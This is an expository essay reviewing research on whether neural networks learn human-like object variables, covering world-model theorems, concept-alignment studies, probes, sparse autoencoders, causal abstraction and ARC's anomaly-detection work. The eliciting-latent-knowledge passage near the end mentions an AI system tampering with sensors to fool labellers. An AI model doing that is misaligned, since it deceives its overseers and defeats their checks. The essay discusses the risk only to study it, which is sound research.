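Here U is the score and a is the action. If the robot has no information about the fall, its best option is to throw every strawberry away and score 0, because serving them all averages −0.1 points. If it remembers the fall, it serves the clean ones and averages 0.9. Remembering the fall therefore raises its average score by 0.9 points, while remembering the curtain doesn't raise it at all. A robot that could only serve would gain nothing from remembering the fall either, because it couldn't act on the information. So the best variables to remember depend on the available actions as well as the goal.

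Goals also affect how a model should arrange what it knows. Demski points out that in condensation, the theory of sorting information by what it is relevant to, a good arrangement depends on which questions people will ask. Suppose a strawberry is equally likely to be red or green and, independently, ripe or unripe. If visitors ask a clerk about its colour or its ripeness, the clerk should keep one notebook for each, and every answer requires one bit. If they instead ask whether it is ripe, or whether its colour "matches" its ripeness (red and ripe, or green and unripe), the clerk should keep one notebook for ripeness and one for matching. A clerk with notebooks for colour and ripeness would have to fetch both to answer the question about matching.

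Both arrangements hold the same two bits, and neither is better in itself. Condensation's agreement theorem assumes that the two models are built to answer the same questions, so it can't show that a machine built to answer different questions would use human concepts.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A robot with a single goal can ignore almost everything else. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* what an agent must know to pursue many goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal can require up to n steps in order, such as "reach the table, then move the strawberry". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

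They proved that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability P, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses choices between incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a nudge moves the strawberry. We let the agent choose between two goals that both involve nudging it 100 times. In one, the strawberry must move at most k times, and in the other, more than k times. If each goal starts with a different action, the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing, and a competent agent will pursue the more likely one. If its choice switches when k is near 30, the probability that a nudge moves the strawberry is near 0.3.

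For an event with probability 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps must have a model accurate to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, its model can be off by up to 0.14. For an event with probability 0.01, even the perfect agent's model can be off by about 0.02, which is enough to treat the event as impossible. Rare events that matter to people can therefore still be missing from the model.

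A second theorem shows that many-step goals are essential. An agent that cares only about the next state can act perfectly even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. This limit doesn't apply to a network that predicts the next frame, because it outputs probabilities directly. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered longer goals.

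The theorem takes the states as given and assumes that the agent can fully observe them. If the states are the 64 arrangements of the strawberry's turntable and the fan, we recover a table of moves among them, and nothing in the table marks the strawberry as a separate object. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about latent variables when it can't see part of the world. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible changes such as eating the strawberry.

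The theorem does suggest how goals could lead an agent to the variables people care about. Suppose all the goals concern the strawberry's slot, and the fan doesn't affect how the slot changes. The theorem then applies to the slots alone, so a competent agent must know how its actions move the strawberry but may know nothing about the fan. Similarly, an agent that competently pursues many goals stated in human terms must have information about the variables in those goals. If one goal is to protect the original painting, the agent must keep track of that painting through an unnoticed swap, even though doing so barely improves its predictions of the next frame.

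### Do language models sort things as people do?

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people which things belong to everyday categories and how typical they are. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used these ratings, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 language models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The study left out the strongest commercial models because it needed access to internal activations.

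The team used k-means, an algorithm that looks for tight clusters, to group each model's internal codes for the items, then compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, so size was not the main factor.

The models matched people's typicality ratings much less well. The team measured how close each item's code was to the code for its category, for example "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and the ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. A model could store typicality in some other way, so this test may underestimate how well the models capture it.

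Shani and colleagues then scored groupings by the sum of two costs, where a lower total is better:

$$\mathcal{L}=I(\text{item};\text{group})+\beta\times(\text{average squared distance from the group's centre})$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For example, dividing eight fruits into two groups of four gives 1 bit, while putting each fruit in its own group gives 3 bits. The second term penalises groups whose members have very different codes. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of groups tested. The team concludes that language models favour compression, while people keep categories that are less compact but more useful for flexible reasoning.

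That conclusion may be right, but the comparison favours the models. The second term measures distances between codes in a model, and k-means forms clusters to make those distances small. The formula also leaves out what people want to do with their categories. By Demski's argument, a grouping that is inefficient by this formula can still be efficient for answering the questions people ask.

### Do models that see images come closer?

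In a different test, people see three objects and choose the odd one out. Given a strawberry, a fire engine and a banana, someone who goes by colour will choose the banana, and someone who goes by kind will choose the fire engine. Researchers have collected about 4.7 million such judgments covering 1,854 objects and found that 66 dimensions, such as whether something is metallic, predict the choices well.

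Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgments from language models, some of which could process images. These judgments also produced 66 interpretable dimensions, which the team describes as fundamentally similar to human dimensions but not identical.

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, measured how often models make the same choices as people. Guessing would match 33.3% of the time. Because people often disagree, the estimated ceiling is only 68.7%. Three versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take both images and text, gave these results:

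| Parameters | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training on human dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

With reasoning, the untrained models scored 54–62% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The last column shows models trained on written explanations based on the human dimensions. Just telling the smallest model which dimension mattered most for each choice lowered its score from 53.4% to 49.0%. The models could evidently name and discuss human dimensions without weighing them as people do.

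Text-only models also recover part of this structure. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found human-like relations between concepts in such models, but the models matched people's odd-one-out choices less often than agreement between people would allow. They also seemed to differ from people on visual dimensions.

### What do image networks learn without text?

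All the models above learned from human writing. We might learn more about which variables come from the world itself by studying a network trained on images alone, but most image networks also learn from human labels. VGG-16, for example, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 human categories. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, derived 70 dimensions from its odd-one-out choices and 68 from people's. People's dimensions mostly concerned what things are or what they are for. Many more of the network's dimensions than people's concerned appearance, such as being round, green or stringy. So even a network trained on human categories can compare objects differently from people.

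Some networks learn from images without labels. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) found that layers that encode which objects appear together tend to match human similarity judgments better. How often two objects appear together had a correlation of 0.37 with how similar people find them. This suggests one way a network could learn human-like relations without words, though people still arranged the photographed scenes and chose to record them. Photographs can also contain writing, so removing captions doesn't fully remove language. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) studies how image networks learn relations between the meanings of words that they see only as pictures.

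In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) varied the distinctions a network had to learn. They took the internal codes of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and split a large set of photographs in half along each of the three directions in which the codes varied most, which gave eight broad classes. They then trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into these classes.

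These networks matched human similarity judgments better than networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories, CLIP itself, or DINO, which learns without labels. The eight-class network matched people's judgments more closely than the 1,000-category network on 82% of the objects. Training on eight handmade classes also gave a better match than training on the 1,000 categories. The handmade classes combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, indoor or outdoor, and whether an object fits in the hands, which depends directly on how people can act.

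Coarse classes did not help when they were based on the wrong distinctions. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by the main patterns of variation in the raw pixels, networks trained on the resulting classes matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did. Those patterns mostly reflect brightness and contrast, which a small model trained to reconstruct images would store first. Pressure to simplify can therefore lead a model away from human categories unless something else selects the right distinctions.

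### Which people, and which world?

Human concepts also vary. To a botanist, a banana is a berry and a strawberry isn't, while a cook would say the opposite. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and some languages use one word for both blue and green. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago and early hunters probably had rich sets of concepts we no longer understand. If people's concepts change with their tools and goals, a predictor can't match all of them at once.

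Freiesleben thinks neural networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. The non-human ones include textures that help classify images but people don't use. This counts against the idea that prediction leads to one definitive set of abstractions, but not against the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which different minds draw on a limited stock of abstractions.

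One reply is that differences between languages may be smaller than they look. Shani and colleagues quote the linguist William Croft, who holds that languages have different categories but map them onto a common conceptual space. Wentworth and Lorell's one-way translations fit this view. A speaker with two words for blue can translate into a language with one, because both words translate to the same word. The cook's and botanist's categories are harder to reconcile, since neither determines the other, but someone who knew each fruit's anatomy and culinary use could work out both.

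Another objection is that networks agree with one another because they learn from similar human data, using similar methods. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about a mind with different sensors or a different scale of action. The agreement is also coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, a vision network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of about 1,000 captioned images but only 0.8% in a set of 15 million, while the overlap between networks trained on the same kind of data remained stable. For a captioned picture of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared after researchers corrected for the inflated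 scores that larger networks get, although the trend in shared neighbours remained.

In reply, Wentworth starts from the physical system instead of the networks. Once collisions have scrambled a gas, its energy, volume and number of molecules summarise everything that can still help predict its motion, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a machine. Shared training data can't explain this, because the collisions happen whether or not anyone collects data.

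The reply works well for the gas, although, as Shalizi and Moore argued, the right macrovariables still depend on what an observer measures and how often. It also works fairly well for a strawberry's position, which affects light, touch and the movement of nearby things. But the reply only concerns which information lasts long enough to be useful, and people also care about things that leave almost no trace, such as which painting was the original. No amount of physical structure would lead a pixel predictor to represent that difference.

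## How could an object variable be located inside a trained network?

Suppose the network that watches the kitchen has a variable for the strawberry's position. For each frame, one of its layers produces perhaps 1,000 numbers, called activations, and no label shows which number or combination of numbers gives the position. Researchers can name a variable and search the activations for a match, or they can first split the activations into parts and then check whether any part tracks the strawberry.

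### Training a probe

To look for a variable we can name, we can train a probe. We run 10,000 frames through the network, save the activations h for each one, and label each frame by whether the strawberry is in the left half of the tray. We then adjust a list of weights w and a constant b until

$$P(\text{left}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for frames with the strawberry on the left and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new frames, the activations contain the information in a simple format.

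A probe's good score doesn't show that the network uses the information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. The score may not even be good evidence about the activations, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, list several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. One way to measure memorisation is to give each kind of input an arbitrary label and test how well the probe learns those labels. Researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

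A probe can also learn the wrong variable. Suppose someone usually opens the curtain when the strawberry is on the left, so the two agree in 95% of frames (a correlation of 0.9 if each happens half the time). A probe for the strawberry's position will then score 95% even if it reads only the curtain.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how much such correlations matter. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or fantasy). They varied how often two of these, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together, and trained probes on the activations of two unmodified language models. The probes recovered the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. In theory, a couple of sentences in which one concept appears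 without the other are enough to tell the two apart, but the probes needed more.

It therefore helps to test each probe on the other concepts too. The team checked that each probe did well on its own concept and no better than chance on the other three. Likewise, a probe for the strawberry should do no better than chance at predicting the curtain across frames where the two vary independently.

### Sparse autoencoders

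A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here z lists how strongly each feature is active. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. In the common TopK design, σ keeps only the k largest entries. Ideally, one feature would be active exactly when there is a strawberry in the picture.

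If the features were the network's own variables, a second autoencoder with a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that this often doesn't happen. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that the features are a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

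Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and at most 64 active at once. They counted two features as the same if the angle between their directions was less than about 46 degrees. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

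Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tend to respond to punctuation and word fragments, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and broader meanings.

But together the unstable features span much the same subspace in every run, so they aren't just noise. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An object's position could cause the same instability. The strawberry's horizontal and vertical positions span a plane, and one autoencoder might divide that plane into left, right, near and far while another divides it along the diagonals. The plane would be stable even if none of the features were, so a subspace is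 a better candidate for a position variable than a single feature.

The share of stable features also depends on how many features are active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% are stable with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. A ranking based on six statistics from a single run placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, so researchers may not have to train dozens of copies to find out which features to trust.

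A convincing description of a feature is weaker evidence than the feature's stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features were stable.

Even a stable feature may be only part of a variable. Mueller and colleagues needed at least ten features to capture most of what an autoencoder encoded about one concept. Most features tracked a single concept, yet increasing one of them usually changed other concepts, which together typically shifted about three times as much as the intended one. But the main test pushed each feature to five times its highest normal value, so smaller changes might affect other concepts less.

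### Swapping in a value from another input

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network uses a variable. Researchers write a simple model of the computation, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable in the model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think it first adds x and y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with the saved ones. The result depends on what L holds:

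| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| Only x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final answer | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

An output of 12 supports our hypothesis, but other hypotheses could also predict 12 for this pair of inputs, so researchers test many pairs and report how often the output matches the prediction. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. The network that scored 88% on a hard test partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm, while the one that scored 46% showed no sign of doing so.

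In the kitchen example, we would take the candidate variable's value from a frame with the strawberry in slot 6 and insert it into the network while it processes a frame with the strawberry in slot 2. The network should then predict the strawberry near slot 6, with the fan and the curtain as they were in the second frame.

A variable may be spread over many activations, so researchers often transform the activations, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and then reverse the transformation. They train this transformation, called an *alignment map*, to make the swaps succeed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a simple model can match a network under every intervention without showing where the network represents each variable. The variables can be located only if each has its own block of coordinates.

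### When the alignment does the work

If the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, a successful swap proves almost nothing. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map can match almost any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. They assume that the possible inputs form a list, possibly infinite, that different inputs give different activations, and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting that produces it. The network must also perform the task correctly and have enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

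The proof relies on the activations identifying the input. A complicated enough map can recover the two frames used in a swap, compute the algorithm's output itself, and produce activations that make the network give that output.

This happened in experiments too. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. With nonlinear maps, swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

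Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test much more informative. With linear maps, the swaps were nearly perfectly accurate only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. But networks seem to store some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues say that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Testing the map on new material also helps. The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that didn't appear in the training sentences.

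*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can be misleading. Suppose one activation, c, is +1 when the curtain is open and −1 when it is closed, and the rest of the network ignores it. Increasing another activation, s, moves the predicted strawberry to the right. We take a frame with the curtain closed, where (c, s) = (−1, 0), and one with it open, where (c, s) = (1, 0). If we replace only the closed frame's component along the diagonal c = s with the open frame's, we add 1 to both activations and get (0, 1). The predicted strawberry moves to the right, so the curtain seems to control the strawberry even though the network never connects them.

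The team found false variables of this kind in real language models. In one model, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, a hypothesis the team chose because it was absurd. Their other example looked plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might store the fact that it has to carry a one. Using a linear map, the team found a place in Llama 3.1 8B where swapping in "no carry" tended to lower the answer by ten, as predicted (from 91 to 81 in this case). But when they deleted that part of the activations, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

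Deleting a candidate is therefore a useful further check, though not a conclusive one, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output can also help. These were the same in a genuine variable for whether a noun is singular or plural, but at right angles in the false variables.

### Looking for the reason behind a pattern

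With probes and swaps, someone has to say in advance what the variable is. An earlier proposal from late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, looks instead for the reason why a model predicts some pattern. (The Center does theoretical research on AI alignment.)

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that follows a fixed rule. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Like the particles in rule 54, it moves although no cell does. Suppose scientists who know nothing about the grid see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which are 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, the pattern "A fires, and B fires exactly 100 steps later" would occur on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps.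 It actually occurs on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

The scientists train a model to predict the readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and then applies the rule. To explain the paired pattern, we can first treat all the cells as independent, but that predicts no excess. We then add the possibility that the five cells of a glider appear at the start by chance, nothing gets in the glider's way, and it crosses A and then B. This raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is still too low but 40 times the chance rate.

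We can now use the explanation to detect gliders without anyone having to recognise one by sight. For each new paired pattern, we check whether the five cells appeared in the model and had a clear path.

The sensors might also give a false positive, either by firing coincidentally or because some other pattern grows between them and sets off both. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors and rare mechanisms account for the rest. The Center proposes accepting a new case only if every explanation of at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data also covers that case. An explanation that omits the rare mechanisms still accounts for 99.99%, so the detector rejects cases they caused. It would also reject cases caused by a machine built to fake a glider.

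But this rule could reject every new case, because each has some rare property, such as its date. "Gliders cause the pattern, except on 5 March" explains nearly all the training data but doesn't cover a glider on 5 March. The Center hopes to rule out such explanations on the grounds that the reasoning about gliders never uses the date.

The detector may also reject real gliders with unusual origins, such as those from a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. Our explanation included the glider forming by chance at the start, so a glider from a gun doesn't fit it.

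To solve this, the Center suggests looking for the *latest common cause* of the two readings. The gun and the passing glider both cause A and B to fire, but the glider comes later. The detector would therefore consider only explanations that cover the correlation in the training data and also cover both A and B firing in the new case. If one glider crossed both sensors, any such explanation should also cover why they fired together, wherever the glider came from. If a different glider crossed each sensor, A and B can have separate explanations, and the detector rejects the case. The Center wasn't sure this would work, partly because it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case.

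By the same method, a strawberry is whatever normally makes a certain shape, red colour, seeds, green stem and flavour occur together. A plastic strawberry doesn't qualify, and neither does an atom-by-atom replica, because a copying machine, not the usual causes, made its properties occur together. The essay defends this result, but most cooks would call the replica a strawberry. The method is better suited to the original painting and its copy, where history is what matters, though it works only if the model tracks that history.

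### What the Center has done since

Nobody has yet built such a detector for a trained network. In the 2026 overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes work on detecting good results with the wrong causes as mostly "on the back burner" and says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

The Center now concentrates on the more general problem of explaining how networks behave. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that we can always estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as by running it on random inputs. This is meant to hold on average over random networks of a given design. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that does this for one simple type of network with random weights. Training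 adds structure that such a method would miss, so the Center plans to record new structure as it appears during training.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, still expects explanations to help people define training goals in terms of the causes of what they observe. But he writes in *Returning to ARC* that the Center has spent little time on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably harder. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that a search for explanations would have to cover rare, dangerous behaviour that hardly affects a model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that hardly affects it. Fake strawberries are a mild example, because an explanation of why the model predicts well can leave them out if they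 are rare enough.

### Labels record what people believe

A probe trained on thousands of labelled strawberries may learn to predict what people believe is there rather than what is there, because people label what they think they see. Suppose 10 frames out of 1,000 show a plastic strawberry that fooled the labeller. A readout that tracks the truth matches 990 of the labels, while one that tracks what a person would believe matches all 1,000, so training favours the second. If we remove the ten mistakes, both readouts fit the data perfectly, and we still have no reason to expect the probe to be right in cases where people would be fooled.

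The network may well contain the information a belief readout needs. If it learned from footage of people, tracking their beliefs would have helped it predict what they did, as in the example of the swapped paintings. Even if the footage contained no people, the readout could rely on the fruit's appearance.

The Alignment Research Center calls the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred *eliciting latent knowledge*. Better labels help when someone can check them, for example by cutting the fruit open, but not when people can't detect a deception. The Center points out that an AI system might tamper with sensors in ways that fool the labellers.

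In some cases a swap could distinguish the two readouts. A plastic strawberry and a real one may look the same today, but only the real one will be mouldy in a fortnight. We could record the candidate's value when the network processes a frame with a real strawberry, then insert that value when it processes a frame with a plastic one. If the long-range forecast then includes mould, the candidate stands for more than appearance or what someone believes. This test works only if the difference eventually affects something the network predicts.

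### Search criteria from the theory

Candidates for an object variable could come from probes, features or subspaces. Based on the theory of coarse-graining and shared latents, we could test whether each candidate has the properties an object variable should have, whatever we call it.

An object variable should be close to having information closure, meaning that its past values predict its next value almost as well as the network's full activations do. To test a candidate V, we can train one predictor on V's recent values and another on all the activations, then compare their forecasts of the next V. If the first predictor leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty and the second leaves 0.28, V is close to closure. If the second leaves only 0.05, V is missing important information, such as the strawberry's velocity.

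The closest equivalent of this test on real vision networks uses changes in colour instead of changes over time. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) asks whether a layer's activations are enough to predict what they would be if an object's colour changed. This is possible exactly when any two pictures whose activations match before the change also have matching activations after it, a condition similar to the one for merging states safely. Sun predicted the activations for a new hue with errors of 0.17–0.40%, but such changes were harder to carry out in deeper layers.

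Sun also shows why a probe can't replace this test. Suppose a layer keeps a number u and discards another number, v. A probe reads u perfectly, but if the change in the world swaps u and v, the layer doesn't contain the new value of u, because that value is the old v.

A second test uses Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions for a natural latent. To test redundancy, we could cover all but one patch of the picture, see whether V keeps its value, and repeat this for other patches. We would need to cover the rest because a transformer passes information between patches, so its activations for a patch of tablecloth may encode the strawberry's colour. To test mediation, we would measure how much information the patches still share once we know V. Nobody seems to have published a test of these conditions on a trained network's activations.

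A third test is whether V has its own subspace. Shai and colleagues found that the parts of artificial processes did in small transformers, and we could apply their comparison of directions to the strawberry and the fan. But separate subspaces don't guarantee separate effects. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once in language models, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing each alone, which they take as a sign of separate subspaces. Yet each feature still affected unrelated concepts.

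Each test would accept some variables that aren't objects and reject some that are:

| Test | Could wrongly accept | Could wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| V predicts itself | A constant, or the brightness of the room | A strawberry that a cook is moving |
| Each part of the picture determines V, and V explains what the parts share | The colour of the lighting | A strawberry that shows in only one patch |
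| V has its own subspace | A shadow that moves independently | Two identical strawberries that the network encodes together |

A variable that passes all the other tests, and that the network demonstrably uses, might still track the red patch instead of the strawberry. Testing it on a red pepper and an unripe strawberry would show which one it tracks.
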